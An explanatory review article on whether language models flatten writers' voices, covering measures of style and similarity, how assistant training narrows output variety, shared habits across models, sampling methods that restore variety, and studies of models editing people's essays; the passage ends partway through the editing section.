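# Whether generative AI flattens subjective writing and description toward one default voice

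## What voice and subjective content are, and how sameness is measured

Language models are computer systems that learn to predict text and then go through further training to follow instructions. People use them to draft letters, tidy essays, write reviews and describe pictures. The results often sound alike, and researchers have begun to ask whether the differences between writers are wearing away. They call such a loss of difference homogenisation. It matters most in writing where the reader cares who is speaking. Take an invented passage of memoir:

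> My gran kept the good biscuits in the tin marked FLOUR so we wouldn't find them, and we always found them. I'm not saying she didn't know. She'd count them when she thought we were asleep, out loud, nine, there were twelve, and then she'd laugh. I can't open a tin of anything now without hearing it.

And an equally invented polish of it, in the manner of a writing assistant:

> My grandmother used to hide her best biscuits in a tin labelled "Flour", although we invariably discovered them. Looking back, I suspect that she knew all along. Once she believed we were asleep, she would count the remaining biscuits aloud and laugh quietly to herself. It is a small, tender memory that has stayed with me ever since.

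The polished version keeps the tin, the counting and the laugh, but it changes "gran" to "grandmother" and removes six contractions. It replaces the teasing "I'm not saying she didn't know" with a considered judgement. It also cuts the grandmother's arithmetic, so the reader no longer hears her do it. The writer had left the reader to work out that the memory is tender, but the polished version states it.

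### Voice, style and register

Voice means the habits of wording, stance and attention that make a text sound like a particular person. Stance is the attitude a writer takes (the tease), and attention is what the writer picks out (nine biscuits, formerly twelve). Scholars of writing have not agreed on a definition. Matsuda (2011), restating a definition he first gave in 2001, treats voice as the combined effect of features that people choose, knowingly or not, from "socially available yet ever-changing repertoires". On that account, a voice is made from shared language. The biscuit passage draws on a way of talking that many families share, and the polished version has a voice too, though a different one. According to *Voice markers in writing*, recent work defines voice as the author's identity reflected in text, but linguists still disagree about which features mark it. Counting commas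 or pronouns therefore measures, at best, something that goes along with voice.

Style is the measurable part of voice. It includes word choice, sentence length, punctuation and pronoun use. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, describe it as "how something is said". Wang's (2026) survey of methods for identifying who wrote a text, *Authorship identification under domain shift*, distinguishes the formal choices visible in one text from those a writer repeats across many.

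Register is how language varies with purpose, audience and medium. The same person uses different registers in a text message to a sister and a letter to a bank. The border between register and personal style is disputed. Wang describes an argument by the linguist Jack Grieve, who showed that two columnists on the same newspaper could be told apart mainly because they had chosen slightly different registers. If Grieve is right, an assistant that moves everyone into one polished register removes much of what distinguished their writing, even if each person keeps a few favourite words.

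The writing study *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) illustrates these distinctions. An assistant presented as a coach named Emma gave drafts a consistently encouraging stance but not a consistent voice. Assistance personalised to the writer often kept that writer's register and cadence.

A model's default voice is the way it writes when the request doesn't ask for another. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) proposes a stronger term, idiolect, which linguists use for one individual's version of a language. The paper argues that habits look more like an idiolect than a style when they are stable, specific to one model and present at many levels of its language, because a writer can adopt or drop a style at will.

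Subjective content is writing whose value depends partly on who is speaking, such as a memoir, a review, an argued opinion or a reading of a painting. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that sameness is a fault only in some kinds of writing. Ten identical answers to "What is the capital of France?" are fine, but ten requests for story ideas should not all get the same answer. Many requests call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain, where the facts about drugs should stay constant but the range of treatments offered should be wide. Memoir also calls for both, since the date of a funeral should stay the same in every rewrite, but two mourners have no reason to describe the funeral alike.

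### Three claims about sameness

Complaints that AI writing "all sounds the same" run together three separate claims:

- One model repeats itself when it gets the same request many times.
- Different models, from different companies, resemble each other.
- People who use models come to resemble each other.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether each model repeats itself and whether different models resemble each other. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, then compared answers within each model's pool and across the pools of different models. The comparison included no human writers, so any effect on users can only be inferred from it.

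Repetitive model output does not necessarily make users' writing more alike. A model that gives one stock answer to a stock request may still give varied help to people who bring their own facts and drafts. If each model repeated itself but differed from the others, writers using different models would keep some variety as a group. Similarity between models removes that source of variety. Determining whether users' writing converges requires examining their finished texts.

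Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, add the question of whether an individual author can still be distinguished from others once an assistant has rewritten their message. Authors can become unrecognisable even when the group's writing stays as varied as before. This would happen if an assistant gave every user a different personality that was not their own.

### Shift and convergence

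Suppose three writers average 10, 16 and 22 words a sentence, and an assistant rewrites their work in one of two ways.

| | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C | Mean | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 10 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Rewrites that shift | 14 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| Rewrites that converge | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 2 |

In the shift, everyone's sentences get four words longer, but the writers differ from each other as much as before. Only the convergence is homogenisation, because most of the differences between writers disappear even though the average sentence length stays the same.

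The commonest statistic in this research can miss it completely. An effect size expresses a difference between two averages in units of the data's own spread, so that changes in commas and changes in pronouns share a scale. Cohen's d, the usual version, is

d = (mean after − mean before) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The three originals and the shifted rewrites both have a standard deviation of 6, so the shift has a d of 4/6, or about 0.67. The convergence has a d of zero because the mean does not change. Detecting it requires comparing the spreads, and the standard deviation falls from 6 to 1.

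(Effect sizes also come in variants. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. A paired d divides by the spread of the individual changes instead of the spread of the texts. In the shift above every writer changes by the same four words, so that spread is zero and the paired d has no finite value. Paired and unpaired figures should not be lined up as if they were the same quantity.)

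van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, checked for both kinds of change in 300 personal narratives that three models had rewritten. He used effect sizes for the movement of the averages and Levene's test, a standard check on whether two sets of numbers differ in spread, for the narrowing. Contractions show how the two can combine. They fell heavily in transcripts of oral history (d = −1.15) and barely moved in written recollections that were already formal. Van Nuenen describes a slight rise in the recollections and reads it as a pull toward one register from both sides, although the effect size he gives for them, −0.11, would be a slight fall. On either reading, the chatty texts moved toward the formal ones.

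Tests of authorship need the same care. Malik and Awan train a program on each author's original writing, run it on the rewrites, and record how far its accuracy drops. A crude version of this test, applied to the table, assigns each rewrite to the writer whose original average is nearest. The shifted texts, at 14, 20 and 26, go to B, C and C, so only C's is right. The converged texts all go to B, so only B's is right. Accuracy is one in three both times. A drop therefore shows that the rewrites no longer match their authors' known habits, but not, on its own, that the authors have moved closer together. Malik and Awan tested for that by comparing the rewrites with each other, and found that the rewrites had become harder to tell apart.

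### What the instruments register

Counting style markers is the oldest method and the easiest to check. Van Nuenen counts 13 of them, among them the share of function words (words like "the" and "of"), vocabulary diversity, comma and dash frequency, contractions and first-person pronouns. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on which markers someone chooses to count. In the biscuit passage, the average sentence length barely changes, from 14.25 words to 14.5, while contractions fall from six to none. Neither count would detect the lost arithmetic. Van Nuenen acknowledges this limitation and calls his markers proxies for voice.

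Embeddings avoid the hand-picked list. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and researchers compare two lists by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths as vectors, so the score depends only on direction. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because they point the same way, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Unrelated directions score around 0, and opposite directions score −1. The meaning of a high score depends entirely on what the model learned to place close together.

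Meaning embeddings are trained to put texts with similar content close together, and they can miss a change of voice almost entirely. Van Nuenen's rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, even though all 13 style markers had changed. Malik and Awan shuffled the words in their test messages to see how much authorship recognition depended on word order. Accuracy fell from 38.5% to 36% for a program using a meaning embedding, and from 71% to 20.5% for one using LUAR, a style embedding. High scores can also mislead about ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas.

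Style embedding models are trained on pairs of texts, some by the same person and some by different people, to place same-author pairs closer together. But people also return to the same subjects, so a model can match two posts about fishing by their topic instead of their style. Wegmann and colleagues measured how much models rely on this shortcut, using Reddit posts. They calculated the chance that a model rates a same-author pair as more alike than a different-author pair, where 0.5 is random guessing. A model trained without any control for topic scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs were random and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. A model trained on same-conversation pairs was more consistent, scoring 0.71 and 0.69 on the two tests.

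*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets and found no overall winner, though most of the style embeddings beat the best meaning embedding. One version of LUAR was the best at finding other texts by the same author, scoring 77.6 out of 100, but it scored only 10.6 on a test of whether a model puts shared style ahead of shared content. StyleDistance, which was built to ignore content, scored 49.6 and 44.2 on the same two tests. A result from LUAR may therefore reflect topic as well as style.

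Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people write some personal texts, such as apologies and wedding vows, unaided and produce others by editing a model's drafts. They first tested six style embeddings on the unaided texts. The best, again a version of LUAR, ranked the true author first among 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. That is accurate enough for comparing group averages, but it is weak evidence for telling an individual that a paragraph is not in their style.

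AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Baumler and colleagues used one called Pangram as a second check on how model-like their participants' texts were. A detector has no information about the particular writer, so a text can score low and still sound like somebody else. The score can also change much more than the style does. When one participant edited a model's apology letter, the Pangram score dropped by 0.999, nearly its full range, while the letter's style similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20. Malik and Awan cite earlier work on paraphrase and warn that heavily rewritten messages may escape detectors altogether, which would leave a text that nobody can trace to its author or identify as machine-assisted.

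### The writer's own ear

Another test is to ask writers whether a text sounds like them. Baumler and colleagues asked participants how well each text captured their style. The ratings had a correlation of 0.244 with LUAR's scores, which means the two measures share about 6% of their variation. Participants were content with edited drafts that still measured closer to a model's writing than to their own.

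Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the comparison used two unaided texts per person, written for different tasks from the edited ones. The rest may arise because people overlook traces of the model, or because the embedding gives weight to features that no writer cares about.

Writers can also feel that a text is theirs without recognizing their voice in it. In *TombWriter* (2026), a study of people writing stories with an AI system, several participants claimed the finished text as their own but said it did not sound like them. A reader who knows the writer may disagree with both the writer and the software. Malik and Awan's figures cover recognition by computer and don't show whether a friend or colleague would still know who had written the message.

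## How training gives a model a default voice

The polished biscuit passage has a composed, slightly formal manner that its writer never asked for. A language model picks up this manner after it has learned to predict text, as its developers turn it into an assistant. Researchers can follow the change by comparing versions of one model from different points in its training.

### From many writers to one assistant

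A model is first trained to predict the next word in text by millions of authors. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The resulting base model has no single voice, because predicting well means matching the style of the text it is continuing, whether that is a sermon or a forum quarrel.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the author had written next. The main comparison covered 8,290 texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe registers. The base versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, used these features at close to human rates, but the versions further trained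 as assistants differed much more from human writing. A simple classifier could tell base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, and it was far more accurate on text from the assistant versions.

Assistant training usually begins with a set of requests paired with good replies written by people or other models. Developers train the base model to reproduce those replies. Preference tuning comes next, often with a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code.

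Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied a model's answers were after each training step. They used Olmo 3, whose makers publish the intermediate versions, and drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remained, measured by the distances between embeddings of the answers' meanings.

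| Version of Olmo 3 | After example answers | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The two versions probably differ at the first step because their examples came from different sources. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model, trained on examples from a wider set of sources, and regained part of the lost variety. Other versions went straight to reinforcement learning, without the examples or preference tuning, and kept 93% of the variety on average. Whether training on examples narrows or widens a model's range depends on the model and the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

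Developers get better-rated stories in exchange for less variety. On story prompts, 16 attempts by the base model amounted to about 6.9 different stories, by a measure that discounts near-duplicates, and 16 by either finished model amounted to about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the versions that had kept their variety won only about half. The judge was itself a commercial assistant, so its preferences may reflect some of the same tuning. Think's wording became more varied over the same training, so the narrowing was mainly in the stories' content.

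Grammar is better evidence about voice. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write the opening paragraphs of New York Times stories from the headline and first three words, then analysed the results with a detailed computer grammar of English. Assistants such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 used a narrower range of constructions and word types than base models from 2023, while the newspaper's own prose barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The assistants also gave fewer names, dates and measurements, the same kind of detail as the count of biscuits cut from the polished memoir. But the study compared different model families with different prompts, so its result is weaker evidence of the effect of tuning than a comparison within Llama 3 or Olmo 3.

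### Preference tuning and typicality bias

In preference tuning, people rate or compare answers, and developers commonly train a second program to predict those judgements as a score, the reward. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high rewards, subject to a penalty for moving far from where it started. The ideal balance between reward and penalty has an exact form:

p\*(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

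Here y is one answer to a given prompt, p0(y) is its probability before preference tuning, p\*(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its reward. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. ∝ means "proportional to", so the products on the right must be rescaled to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by 1, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5.

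This formula doesn't narrow the choice among answers with equal rewards. If raters gave twenty possible openings for a memoir the same score, the tuned model would choose among them just as it did before tuning.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't score them the same, because people favour text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology, such as that people come to like what they have met often and tend to judge easily read text as truer. To put the bias into the formula, they split the reward into two parts (leaving aside noise):

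r(y) = u(y) + α · log p0(y)

The first part, u(y), is the answer's real quality. The second uses the base model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give to it. Since exp(α · log p0(y)/β) is the same as p0(y) raised to the power α/β, the tuned model becomes

p\*(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

Any α above zero makes the power greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Suppose a model has three equally good phrasings, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 78, 17 and 5%. The raters like the first phrasing only a little better than the third, but training increases its lead from 2.5 to 1 to more than 15 to 1.

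Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. In 6,874 pairs of answers where both had the same correctness score, they found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of that preference may be deserved, because two correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula above, because it is based on average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. It still establishes the direction of the bias, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove that bias.

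Typicality bias is a good explanation of why preference tuning narrows a model further, but much of the narrowing happens earlier, when the model is trained on examples. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, continue poems, and scored the variety of the results out of 100. The base model scored 45.4, the version trained on examples 20.8, and the version after preference tuning 10.8. More than two thirds of the loss came from training on examples, which involves no ratings. In both versions of Olmo 3, training on examples also reduced variety more than preference tuning did.

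### The default voice in grammatical terms

The comparison by Reinhart and colleagues also gives the most detailed description of what the voice is like. These are the rates for GPT-4o, with invented examples from the biscuit story:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate against human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Laughing quietly*, she counted the biscuits | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That she knew* was obvious | 2.6 times |
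| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | her *concealment* of the biscuits | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | *warmth and laughter* | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | the biscuits *were hidden* | about half |

Prose with these habits is dense and full of nouns, which would suit an encyclopedia, but GPT-4o wrote this way when continuing film scripts and conversations. It also used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as the human writers did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models make similar changes when they rewrite people's essays, cutting pronouns and adding nouns and adjectives.

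Typicality bias does not easily explain why models overuse "tapestry". A preference for familiar text should make common words more common, but "tapestry" is rare in human prose. Part of the explanation may be that preference tuning usually starts from a model already trained on example answers. In that case, the starting model p0 includes any habits it learned from those examples, and sharpening will exaggerate them.

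Tuning may also make a model's fiction repetitive by narrowing the material it draws on. According to Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Nearly 90% contained names like Elias, Mara or Elara, settings like lighthouses, or jobs like clockmaker. Such details are rare in the one training set the researchers could inspect, where most stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content. If tuning steers a model away from both, the model has few stories left to draw on and reuses the same elements. Nobody has yet traced the habit through the stages of training to confirm this.

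Not all of these traits have lasted, and vocabulary changes fastest. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared abstracts that several generations of models wrote for the same 100 titles. Two models from the 2024 generation used each of that period's favourite words, including the verbs for "emphasise" and "explore", in 33 to 77% of abstracts. A 2026 OpenAI model used them in 1 to 6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 6 to 20%. Both newer models had other favourites, so a reader who looks for "tapestry", a word typical of GPT-4o, may miss newer models' writing.

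The grammatical habits have proved more durable, at least in open models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models including Llama 8B, Gemma 12B and several versions of Qwen with human authors in several registers. Every model overused present participial clauses and nominalisations in every register, except for the Qwen models when writing stories.

The best evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), a study of nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The study counted constructions that slow readers down, rather than participles or nominalisations. All nine models used unusual word sequences more than people do, and more often paired an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating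 its own tail." In chat, most of the models also stacked nouns and dropped the optional "that" from relative clauses more than the human baseline, which was film and television subtitles.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on maths and code favours compression, because a correct answer earns the reward whether or not it reads well. To test this, they trained a small model with a penalty for length. It moved toward shorter and less human constructions, including some the training hadn't covered. The experiment demonstrates a possible cause, but it can't show that the same thing happened in the commercial models. The trend may not last, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

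Current models also often use contrasts of the form "X rather than Y" and "X, not Y". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in its sample of 2026 research papers as in 2019. Heavy use was characteristic of the commercial models it tested, which is consistent with the habit coming from those companies' preference data, though outsiders can't examine that data.

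### Whether different companies' models share one voice

*Artificial Hivemind* made the best-known case that different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues found that answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group were about weaving.

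The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look, because answers with different ideas score about as high as the bottom of that range. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas passed 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as a sign of convergence. Its own same-prompt pairs passed two to three times as often, so an effect remains, though a smaller one. The answers do converge on the river metaphor, which appeared in 90% of those that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from Jiang's team, while weaving appeared in about 3%. But time was one of the least varied of 12 topics they tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus.

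Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, collected the human answers that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, which involved listing unusual uses for an object such as a fork, producing a chain of associated words, and naming ten words as unrelated as possible. For the statistical tests, they kept one model from each of seven developers so that similarities between models from the same developer wouldn't inflate the result. Individually, the models were as original as the people or more so, but their answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. Telling the models to be more creative helped only slightly. Because some volunteers might have used chatbots, Wenger and Kenett also planned a check against answers that earlier researchers had collected in person before such tools were common.

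This is good evidence that models from different companies produce similar ideas, but not that they share a voice. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with short, list-like answers to keep differences of style out of the comparison.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured content and form separately. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and compared them on 25 features. For each feature they calculated

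N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt. D_inter is the distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from the whole collection. N is 1 if changing models makes no difference, and 0 if two models' answers to one prompt are as far apart as random answers. For overall meaning, D_intra was 0.101, D_inter was 0.176 and D_random was 0.895, so N is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

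| Feature | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.905 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.797 |
| Mix of function words | 0.704 |
| Overlap in exact wording (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Diversity of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The models differ most in how a chat answer begins and signs off and whether it has headings, and a user who pastes a paragraph into a memoir will delete most of those features. They are largely alike in features closer to voice, such as function words and emotional tone, with vocabulary the main exception.

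Other work also finds that models write alike but can still be told apart. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models fell into six separate clusters. For fiction, Reinhart's *llm style* summarises *StoryScope* (2026), in which Russell and colleagues found that AI stories occupy one region of narrative possibilities and human stories spread more widely, though a story's features could still identify which model wrote it.

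Models are growing more alike by some measures and less alike by others. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using embeddings to compare the meaning of their answers. The average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on everyday open-ended requests. Qiu and colleagues also found a decline when they compared embeddings of answers from 15 open models from 2024 to 2026. When they matched the answers sentence by sentence instead, the distance between models rose by 9.6%. The gap between models changed significantly on 21 features and widened on 14 of them. Over the same period, each model became more repetitive on most features. Most of these 15 models were small, so the largest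 commercial systems may behave differently.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the likely reasons that rival companies' models resemble each other: overlapping collections of web text, similar designs, the same prediction task, and similar tuning methods. Developers also train models on other models' output, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. Companies disclose too little about their data for anyone to determine how much each factor contributes.

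### Recovering variety by sampling

Raising a model's temperature can make its answers more varied, but many may still be similar. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. In the worked example above, a temperature of 3 would exactly cancel the power of 3 and restore the original 50, 30 and 20%. But real models apply temperature to one token at a time, and raising it also makes nonsense more likely. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a safeguard that discards the least likely tokens, and 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

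Sometimes the imbalance is too large for a higher temperature to correct. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models produced the same option more than 94% of the time on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. On some prompts, the favourite's lead exceeded 14 on a natural-logarithm scale, which is over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave it at more than a thousand to one.

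A tuned model can often describe a range of answers that it won't produce when asked for one at a time. Verbalized Sampling uses this ability by having the user ask for, say, five stories with a probability for each, and pick from the list. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model continued the words "Without a goodbye". Asked directly three times, it wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured variety to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of direct requests. In the fully tuned Tülu 3, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

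Human raters saw a gain too, on a scale where 1 means very similar and 4 very dissimilar.

| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit came from asking for five. The probabilities made more of a difference to poems and stories.

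Rewording the request can also help, though it is less clear what this changes. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. The variety of the pooled answers more than doubled by one embedding measure, but the number of distinct ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. *Intent Factored Generation* tries to vary the ideas directly by having the model sample a few keywords or a summary at a high temperature, then write the text to fit. Developers can also act during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods such as DivPO, which keeps good but unusual answers when selecting the data for preference tuning.

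All these methods give a user more to choose from, which may be enough for brainstorming, but they don't give the model any information about the user. A person's voice is a narrow range, since someone who says "gran" says it nearly every time. Suppose a particular writer would always use the third phrasing in the worked example, the one at 20%. The tuned model produces it 5% of the time. A perfect sampling method would restore it to 20%, but the model would still choose somebody else's phrasing four times out of five. Over ten independent choices like this, the model would have about a one in ten million chance of matching the writer every time. Full variety returns the model to the mixture of writers it first learned from, and picking out one of them requires some evidence of how that person writes.

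## What changes when a model edits someone's writing

Unlike a model writing from scratch, a model editing a draft has evidence of how the author writes. If it used this evidence well, it could correct the text without changing the voice. Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues tested how well models do this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They observed people writing essays with access to a chatbot, had models revise essays that students had already revised on their own, and compared AI-written reviews of scientific papers with human ones.

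### Essays on money and happiness

In the first study, Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They picked 45 people at random to write alone. The other 55 could use a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, however they liked.

The researchers counted 28 of the 55 people as light users, meaning those who estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their text and whose chat records were consistent with that estimate. Twelve of these light users refused to have the model generate any of their essay. The other 27 people were heavy users, and the main results compare them with the people who wrote alone.

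A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 51%.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. The reported test results convert to a Cohen's d of about 0.5 for creativity and about 1.4 for voice, and the voice difference is very large. Yet these writers reported about as much struggle as people who had written alone and were about as satisfied with their essays, so they didn't seem to mind the loss of voice. That may be because they were paid $8 for an essay that nobody they knew would read, and someone writing a eulogy might feel differently.

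It is unclear how much of this the model caused. Random assignment makes the 45 and the 55 alike, on average, before anyone starts writing, but the 27 chose to rely on the model and may have differed from the others already. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more likely to have the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. The project page for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* acknowledges that the results are conditioned on this choice. The researchers sorted people into groups before analysing the essays, which prevented them from picking whichever split gave the most striking result but doesn't make the groups comparable.

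The clearest test of the chatbot's effect would compare all 55 people who had access to it with all 45 who didn't. The difference would probably be smaller, because light users' essays and ratings resembled those of people who wrote alone. It would also help to know people's opinions beforehand, but the opening questionnaire covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not money. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that essays written largely by a model take sides less often than essays people write alone. It can't establish that using the model led anyone to give up an opinion.

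The published chats suggest that both explanations are partly true. One heavy user asked for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user then requested an introduction arguing that money is necessary up to a point but can't bring true happiness. The user chose this middle position, but may have taken it from the model's list. Another heavy user asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, and then told the model to reach a conclusion. The model wrote that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted". This user never expressed a view in the chat, so the neutrality came from the model.

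Light use could also remove personal details. One light user pasted in a draft that mentioned laughing at a great joke with family. The model suggested a sentence about "witnessing breathtaking moments, or simply enjoying nature". The writer adopted it, and the joke disappeared from the essay. A loss like this would barely show in the researchers' averages for light users.

### Five ways of asking for an edit

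A model has less to decide when the writer has already finished a draft. For their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Their revisions show how writers use feedback without a chatbot.

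The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all small models that their makers have since followed with newer ones. They tried five instructions:

| Name in the paper | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
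| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The "minimal" label is misleading. The paper describes these edits as necessary corrections only, but the instruction was to rewrite the text, so a model that rewrote every sentence was doing as instructed. The grammar prompt comes closest to a request for a light edit.

To measure changes in vocabulary, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts:

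JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is a word's share of the first text, Q is its share of the second, and Σ means the results are summed over every word. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 0, and two with no words in common score 1. Changing "cars are cool" to "cars are appealing" scores 0.33, because one word in three is different. Some software uses a different logarithm base or reports the square root, so the paper's scores are best compared with each other.

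The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 for vocabulary replacement. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.476 when told to revise. With the "minimal" prompt, the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, so Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary when asked for minimal edits than when asked for general ones.

The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When told to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. The "minimal" prompt produced nearly the same pattern. In an opinion piece, many of the lost pronouns are the "I" and "me" that show whose opinion it is.

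Emotional words also became more frequent, with positive words up by 37 to 54% and negative words up by 24 to 38%, even though the prose was becoming more impersonal. The researchers counted words from a fixed list that assigns emotions to words regardless of context, so a new sentence comparing "benefits" with "hazards" could raise both counts without making the essay more heartfelt.

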